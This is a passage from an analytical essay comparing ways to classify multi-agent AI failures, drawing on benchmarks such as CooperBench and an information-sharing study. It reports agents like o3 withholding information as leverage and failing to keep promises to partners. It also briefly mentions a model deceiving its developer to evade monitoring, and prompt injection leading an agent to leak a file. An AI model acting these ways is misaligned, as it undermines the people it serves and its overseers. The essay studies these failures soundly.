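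The repository's second classification has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The researchers describe it as a classification of hazards and harms, and many of its headings, such as privacy and environmental damage, fit that description. But the domain for AI safety and failures includes causes of harm, such as a lack of robustness. It also contains the subdomain for multi-agent risks. The researchers explain these risks through miscoordination, conflict and collusion, with Hammond and colleagues' seven risk factors as contributing causes.

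The classification is intended to sort risks by their effects, but it has no heading for power cuts, so the outage would probably go under multi-agent risks, a category defined by causes. This is only weak evidence that incentives are the best way to sort such failures, because multi-agent risks appeared in just 7% of the documents and the researchers therefore had few other schemes to choose from.

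The repository is more useful for identifying risks than for judging them. It doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is, or how risks affect one another. Its creators also haven't formally tested whether independent users would put a new risk in the same category.

### Sorting by whose actions led to the harm

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) start from an outcome, society-wide harm, and then ask who was accountable for the technology that caused it. Their questions form a decision tree with six possible answers.

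| Type | Who created the technology, and what they expected |
|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is primarily accountable |
| Bigger than expected | A unified group that expected no major effect on society |
| Worse than expected | A unified group that expected a major effect, but no substantial risk |
| Wilful indifference | A unified group that anticipated harm as a side effect |
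| Criminal weaponisation | A group outside government that intended harm |
| State weaponisation | A state that intended harm |

Every such harm fits somewhere because each question has only two possible answers. Critch and Russell point out that a classification can cover every case and still be useless, for example one that sorts harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. In their view, a classification is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions.

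Critch and Russell's own scheme does fairly well by that standard. The clashing conventions came from two suppliers and the rival bids from two companies, so if an outage of this size counts as harm to society, both cases fall under diffusion of responsibility. A regulator then knows that ordering one company to fix its product may not be enough. Critch and Russell recommend institutions that can observe how systems interact across companies, because there may be no single company that is responsible for preventing the harm or even able to notice it. They also classify the 2010 Flash Crash as diffusion of responsibility.

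If one supplier had built the whole messaging system, the corrupted message would be a case of "worse than expected". The scheme therefore separates this fault from miscoordination and conflict, but it groups those two together. It also makes no further distinctions among failures for which no unified group was accountable. Many failures among agents from different developers would therefore fall into this one category, much as most failures of cooperation are classified as conflict when interests are mixed.

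Critch and Russell's questions concern what people expected and intended, not what the agents were pursuing. Investigators can look for evidence of this in emails, test reports and board minutes, although people may hide what they knew. Critch and Russell also criticise an earlier classification by Roman Yampolskiy for assuming that the creators of an AI system share one intention. When several systems with different objectives are involved, there may be no well-defined intention. The criticism also partly applies to the AI Risk Repository, whose researchers developed their questions about causes from Yampolskiy's scheme.

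### Harms that have not happened yet

Outcomes can be recorded only after they occur, which is too late for the worst ones. Past records are also a poor guide to rare events. If the yearly chance of an outage were as high as 26%, a region would still have about a 5% chance of going ten years without one. A grid operator with no outages in ten years therefore can't rule out a serious problem, especially if the agents started running only last year.

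Near misses provide more data. According to act legal, reports under the EU code should include relevant patterns from monitoring, which can cover near misses. The grid operator could count the evenings when the batteries took over with less than a minute to spare. A rise from two a month to ten would be a useful warning, but an engineer would still have to find out whether the agents were waiting for each other, arguing about money or misreading messages.

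SB 53 goes further and gives an earlier warning by making some behaviour reportable before it hurts anyone. One example is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A defender of outcome labels can reply that assessors can also apply them before a failure happens, by sorting imagined scenarios by the harm they would cause. Recital 110 of the AI Act does this when it describes systemic risks in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", such as major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors. It also mentions causes, such as intentional misuse, unintended control problems and the effects of interaction.

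Safety engineers have a method for working backwards from a foreseen harm, called fault tree analysis, which Critch and Russell used as a model for their own scheme. The harm goes at the top, and each branch tests a condition that could lead to it. For the grid, an assessor could ask:

1. Would both agents receive the correct request? If not, the risk is a communication fault.
2. If they would, do the batteries' owners have to agree on how to divide a payment? If so, the agents might hold out for too long.
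3. If they don't, would both agents use the same rule for starting? If not, they might wait for each other.

The assessor can answer all three questions before deployment from technical tests, contracts and suppliers' documents, without knowing what goals the agents learned in training. But only the top of the tree is an outcome; the first and third questions are about mechanisms, and the second is about the owners' incentives. The tree is also incomplete, since an agent might ignore a correct request or lack the power to meet it.

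This reply is convincing for power outages because everyone knows that grids can fail, but it is less convincing for harms nobody has thought of. In one of Critch and Russell's fictional stories, employers use a public algorithm to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of those applicants can't find work and turn to theft. The police use the same algorithm to choose suspects, and each arrest makes the person look more likely to be arrested again. Someone listing the possible harms of a hiring tool would probably include unfair rejections, but might not think of a rise in theft. To foresee that, an assessor would have to trace how the employers' decisions affect the police's predictions, and how those predictions affect the employers.

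## What would be lost if incentives were left out?

Suppose AI agents for two shipping companies share a crane at a port. Ships keep missing their turn because the agents don't confirm who goes first. A record of the mechanism would show an unconfirmed booking, and a record of the outcome would show what the delay cost. The port couldn't tell from either record whether a better booking system would help. Both agents will use it if their only goal is to keep the crane busy, but if each gains by holding out for the earlier slot, they can do so in the new system too.

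### When does a rule enforce itself?

Some rules need no enforcement because an agent does worse by breaking them. In the ambulance example, if the rule is that both cars move right, a car gets 1 by following it and 0 by breaking it while the other car follows it. A rule that both fishing agents take little does need enforcement, because an agent gets 3 by following it and 4 by breaking it. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to be above 2 to outweigh that gain.

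The research that Hammond and colleagues recommend mostly follows this pattern. For miscoordination, they suggest work on communication, shared conventions and ways for agents to predict one another. For conflict, they suggest payments between agents, credible commitments, principles for dividing gains, and outside rules. They warn that changing the agents' objectives is unlikely to work if self-interested companies developed the agents independently. By contrast, a single owner of both port agents could rewrite their goals.

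However, the categories don't match the remedies exactly. When the invoice agents only slightly prefer different formats, their failure is conflict under the strict definition, yet one announcement solves it. When agents have different ideas of fairness, penalties can make things worse. To choose a remedy, an assessor needs to know whether an agent would gain by breaking the proposed rule, and can't tell this from the label "conflict" alone.

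### Do sanctions work on AI agents?

The study of simulated markets discussed earlier has a longer theoretical companion from January 2026, also called *Institutional AI*. It proposes a "governance graph" that specifies who can act, what others can observe, which actions carry costs, and how to record and review evidence. Prizes and sanctions, such as the fine for overfishing, then change the agents' payoffs until obeying the rules is each agent's best response.

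This approach assumes that agents choose whatever gives them the highest payoff. *Institutional AI* supports the assumption with two earlier studies. In one, researchers asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models had more coherent preferences. In the other, Seror tested about 40 models on moral dilemmas and found that at least one from each major provider behaved as if it were maximising a fairly stable moral utility function.

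That is some evidence that models have stable preferences, but it leaves out other models from the same providers, and a model's answers to a survey may not predict what it does during a long task. Even if an agent's preferences were perfectly coherent, a fine would deter it only if it cared about the money.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that it would. Researchers trained agents to play a video game, CoinRun, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents still ran to the right and ignored it. A fishing agent could similarly learn to maximise its catch without learning to avoid fines for its owner. The owner would still have a reason to retrain or replace the agent, so the sanction could work eventually, but not in time to stop a failure that takes minutes.

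Enforcement only requires agents to respond to rewards in roughly the expected way, even if they aren't perfect maximisers. Researchers can test whether agents respond this way.

### Agents that could help one another for free

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, ran such a test. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information. Other agents held most of the pieces, and a public directory showed who had what. Agents could request and send as many pieces as they liked at no cost, and the sender kept its own copy. All the agents were told to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate.

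If we classify by assigned goals, any failure here is miscoordination. But an agent earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted, so sending information neither raised nor lowered its revenue. If each agent cared only about its own revenue, withholding a piece of information would count as conflict, because sending it would have made another agent better off and nobody worse off.

Yadav and colleagues compared each group with a simple program that requested every missing piece, answered every request and submitted every finished task. The program completed about 204 tasks. They then tried two remedies. In one, they told agents to follow a protocol of requesting what they needed, sending what others requested and submitting finished tasks immediately. In the other, they paid the sender 10% of a task's value for each piece it shared.

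| Model | Tasks completed, compared with the program | Change with the protocol | Change with the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | +2% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | +6% | −5% |
| o3-mini | 50% | +25% | +20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | +78% | +47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | +99% | +75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | +21% | +10% |
| o3 | 17% | +83% | +191% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | +64% | +20% |

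These changes are relative. The payment raised o3 from 17% to about 49% of the program's total, while the protocol raised it to about 31%. An investigator who knew only the instructions would have diagnosed miscoordination and chosen the protocol, the less effective remedy.

The agents' written reasoning supports a different diagnosis for o3. About 39% of its private thoughts mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, while none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's did. One o3 agent planned to "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need," although the environment had no market and the agent would have kept its copy even after sending the information.

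Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from incompetence. When the system answered every request, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini all exceeded 90% of the program's total. When it made every request and left the answers to the agents, all three fell below 20%. The researchers conclude that these models were competent but held information back.

If that is right, all three should have gained more from the payment than from the protocol, but only o3 did. One reason may be that the protocol also told agents to send what others requested, so it addressed withholding as well as confusion. The diagnosis is also uncertain for o3-mini. It completed 50% of the program's total when it made its own requests, but only 17% when the system made them. Its response rate in ordinary play was about 95%, although this measure also counts information that nobody requested.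 The automatic requests may have changed its behaviour instead of revealing that it was already unwilling to share.

The experiment therefore partly supports the argument from remedies. Incentives mattered most for the model that bargained most openly, but the protocol did more than incentives for the other seven. The experiment also shows that agents can respond to a small reward even when their instructions already include the rewarded behaviour.

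### Programmers that could not combine their work

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same program. The agents could not see each other's code, but they could exchange messages at any time. The researchers then merged the two versions and counted a success only if both features passed their tests. For comparison, they had a single agent add both features.

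The agents had little reason to compete. The researchers had checked that the features were compatible, and both agents failed if their work could not be merged. This is close to a common-interest setting, although an agent that cared only about its own feature would have had a different goal from its partner.

| Model | Success with one agent | Success with two agents | Performance kept by the pair, adjusted for difficulty |
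|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 60% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 46% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 63% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 68% |

In principle, agents with the same goal can solve their problem by talking. But letting these agents communicate did not significantly raise their success rate, even though some used up to a fifth of their actions to do so. Communication did reduce clashes between edits to the same lines.

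One failed pair of agents had to extend a function that sorts items into groups. The first agent was adding an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different, which was meant to be off by default. The second was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about which lines to edit. The second agent reported that the first option was on by default, and neither agent corrected this.

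Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination had broken down. In 42%, an agent knew its partner's plan but acted as if the partner's work would not exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26%, the agents didn't exchange the information they needed. The agents that broke promises usually had nothing to gain, but an investigator who assumed that the agents were rivals might mistake a broken promise for cheating.

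These failures suggest that a useful protocol has to do more than let agents exchange messages. The researchers recommend that agents paste the exact code they have agreed on, so that a partner can check a claim without seeing the other agent's copy.

### Does miscoordination fade as models improve?

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI agents become more capable, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse. Someone who recorded only the mechanisms or harms of failures could not test this forecast, because their records would not separate miscoordination from conflict and collusion.

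*CooperBench*'s results support three different answers, depending on how we measure miscoordination. Pairs of stronger models succeeded more often, as the forecast suggests. But the drop in success rate from one agent to two was about 20 percentage points for GPT-5 and only 2 for the weakest model, whose rate was already low. The share of single-agent performance that pairs kept shows no clear trend, since the weakest model kept the most and a middling one kept the least.

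Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between general capability and group performance across eight models. With so few models, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction. The more capable o3 did worse than o3-mini, but one pair of models doesn't show that this is typical.

More recent tests have mixed results. The clearest support for the forecast comes from *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for teams of simulated robots. Average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable as teams grew, while weaker open-weight models declined more sharply.

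*Relic* (2026) describes a system that organises agents into a team, and tests it on *CooperBench* tasks. On 47 of these tasks, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent succeeded 26 times, an ordinary pair 13 times, and a pair organised by *Relic* 28 times. The gap between 26 and 28 could easily be chance, but the gap between 13 and 28 is much harder to explain that way. This newer model still succeeded only half as often when paired with a copy of itself, and better organisation recovered the loss without a stronger model.

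Two other studies found that weaker models often benefit more from teamwork. *MECoBench* (2026) tests agents in simulated physical environments, and most models improved when a second agent joined, especially weak and mid-level ones. In *TeamBench* (2026), where agents have separate roles and tools, a team of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents beat a single agent by 20 percentage points, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 gained only 2.2. But a team can benefit from dividing the work while still coordinating badly, and a model that does well alone has less room to improve. These results are therefore better evidence about when to use a team than about how often its members miscoordinate.

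The way agents are connected also matters. *AgentCollabBench* found that the pattern of connections explained between 7% and 40% of the variation in whether a piece of information survived several handovers. Information was especially likely to be lost when one agent had to combine reports from several others, because that agent dropped requirements that only one report mentioned. The paper concludes that more intelligence can't substitute for better structure. The evidence for this is limited because the four models tested were all small or inexpensive, but it does show that structure matters for such models.

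The forecast is plausible for coordination in absolute terms. Newer models complete more joint tasks, and they matched their choices more often in Cobben and colleagues' game scenarios. But the evidence doesn't support waiting for more capable models to solve the problem, since a strong model can still lose much of its performance without a workable way to combine its efforts.

### Does conflict get worse?

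There is less evidence for the other half of the forecast. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studied public goods games, in which each agent decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. With four agents, for example, each coin in the pot might return 0.4 coins to each agent. An agent that contributes one coin then loses 0.6 coins, but the group receives 1.6 in total. Models trained to reason at length before answering often failed to sustain cooperation, while traditional models were more successful.

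We would expect this if better reasoning helps an agent notice that it can profit from the others' contributions. But reasoning is only one kind of capability, and it can also help agents avoid conflict. A fishing agent that can foresee the lake's collapse has a selfish reason to prevent it, as long as its own restraint makes enough of a difference.

Hammond and colleagues also acknowledge that AI systems could help resolve conflicts by finding better compromises, monitoring agreements or mediating. They claim that improvement is not guaranteed and that AI could increase the speed and scale of conflict. The evidence supports this cautious claim, but it doesn't show that conflict generally increases with capability.

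### Is miscoordination a catastrophic risk?

If miscoordination fades, there may be less reason to treat it as a potential source of catastrophe. An assessor with a limited budget could then spend more on conflict and collusion, which would not fade on their own. This is a benefit of separating the categories, but it depends on more than the failure rate.

Suppose the chance of miscoordination falls from 1% to 0.1% per encounter, while the number of encounters rises from 1,000 to 100,000 a year. The expected number of failures then rises from 10 to 100 a year. If companies also trust more capable agents with more dangerous tasks, each failure could do more harm.

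Hammond and colleagues expect problems to persist where agents must act in a split second, where communication takes too many resources, or where privacy limits what agents can share. All three conditions can occur in critical infrastructure. Two agents controlling batteries could cause a blackout by waiting for each other, even though neither gains from it. One careless handover could do more harm than thousands of failed coding tasks.

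The forecast therefore justifies giving miscoordination a lower priority in slow, reversible tasks where capable agents can talk freely and check one another's work, but not removing it from a list of catastrophic risks without good evidence from fast and dangerous settings.

### When is it worth knowing the cause?

The port example can show how much a diagnosis is worth. All the numbers are invented. The missed crane slots cost the port £1 million a year. An assessor thinks there is a 60% chance that the cause is miscoordination and a 40% chance that it is conflict. The port can afford only one remedy.

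| Remedy | Losses prevented if it is miscoordination | Losses prevented if it is conflict | Expected prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared booking protocol | 80% | 10% | 52% |
| Fines for holding out | 30% | 70% | 46% |

Without further information, the assessor should choose the protocol, which would prevent 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52% of the losses on average. If she could find out the cause first, she would choose the protocol for miscoordination and fines for conflict, which would prevent 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70% = 76% on average. Knowing the cause would therefore prevent another 24% of the losses, or £240,000 a year.

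No real investigation is certain to be right. If it identified the correct cause 80% of the time, whichever cause that was, expected prevention would be about 65%, which is 13 points higher than without an investigation. At 60% accuracy, the gain would be only about 2 points. Because agents' goals are hard to infer, classifying failures by them can lose most of its benefit, even when the two causes need very different remedies.

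Now suppose the port could have a human dispatcher assign the slot whenever the agents haven't agreed within ten minutes, and that this would prevent 85% of the losses in both cases. The assessor would choose the dispatcher whatever the cause, so knowing the cause wouldn't change this decision.

The diagnosis could become valuable again if the dispatcher were expensive, but it would be less valuable if the port could afford both original remedies. If the protocol and the fines work independently, together they would prevent 86% of the losses from miscoordination and 73% of those from conflict, an average of about 81%. The port would then need to know the cause only if it wanted to save money by dropping one remedy.

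The argument from remedies is strongest when an assessor has to choose between remedies that differ greatly and has no good general safeguard. A dispatcher can wait ten minutes when two ships are involved, but not when two trading programs act within a fraction of a second.

### Recording several dimensions separately

An assessor could classify a failure on more than one basis. She could record separately whether people wanted the agents to cooperate, what goals the agents were given, what the evidence shows about their actual goals, how the failure happened and what harm it did. She would give a confidence level for the entry on actual goals, such as the 60% in the port example.

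*AgentDoG* (2026), a system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory for monitoring AI agents, is a precedent. It classifies unsafe behaviour along three dimensions: where the risk comes from, how it appears in the agent's behaviour, and what real-world harm it causes. For example, a web page might contain hidden instructions, the agent might follow them and disclose a file, and a customer might lose their privacy.

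According to the paper, many earlier schemes mix these dimensions in a single list. They treat prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in what an agent reads, as an alternative to unauthorised access. But prompt injection can cause unauthorised access, so one incident can belong to both categories. This criticism resembles the complaint that collusion is defined by a different test from the other two categories.

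*AgentDoG* examines one agent's actions at a time and has no dimension for the relation between agents, so a record for groups would need additional entries. The table applies the longer list to two of the experiments above. Its confidence levels are illustrative judgements.

| | The o3 agents that shared information | The pair that extended the grouping function |
|---|---|---|
| Intended relation | Cooperation | Cooperation |
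| Assigned goals | The group's total revenue | One feature each, with success only if both worked |
| Evidence of actual goals | Some bargaining for advantage (medium confidence) | No sign of rivalry (medium confidence) |
| Mechanism | Agents withheld information and submitted tasks late or not at all | Agents discussed where to edit but did not agree on a default setting |
| Harm | About 83% of the achievable revenue lost | Features did not work together |

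Under a single label based on assigned goals, both cases would be miscoordination. The separate entries give an investigator reason to try paying for sharing in the first case and checking the agreed settings in the second. If someone later showed that the o3 agents had only imitated bargaining language, the investigator could revise one entry and keep the rest.

Classifying failures by incentives takes more work, though some entries need more than others. Khatua and colleagues had GPT-5 label the visible symptoms of failure, and it matched human experts in 48 of 50 cases. But they had to assign the underlying causes by hand, because these required deeper interpretation of how the agents had interacted. Judging evidence about the agents' actual goals would probably take at least as much care.

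Extra entries also give assessors more to disagree about. If two assessors agree on each of five entries 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, their records will be identical only 59% of the time. If they agree on each entry 80% of the time, that falls to 33%. For comparison, the AI judges in *AgentCollabBench* agreed with human annotators on 84–89% of labels, although each judge had only one well-defined behaviour to look for.

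Separating the dimensions doesn't guarantee that people will apply them consistently either. *AgentDoG* describes unauthorised access as a harm in its introduction and as a type of behaviour in its next section. However, separate entries show what a disagreement is about. If one assessor writes "miscoordination" and another writes "conflict", they might disagree about the agents' instructions, the agents' actual goals or the meaning of the labels, and resolving each disagreement would take different evidence.

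A detailed record also makes it harder to count similar cases. Five entries with four options each allow 1,024 combinations, so a few hundred incidents would leave most combinations empty. An assessor could still count cases by one or two entries at a time, for example to see how often agents with identical instructions withhold information.

The port could limit the work by filling in the easy entries first. The assessor would find the intended relation, the assigned goals and much of the mechanism in contracts and logs. She would investigate the agents' actual goals only if the answer could change her choice of remedy and the improvement was likely to justify the effort.
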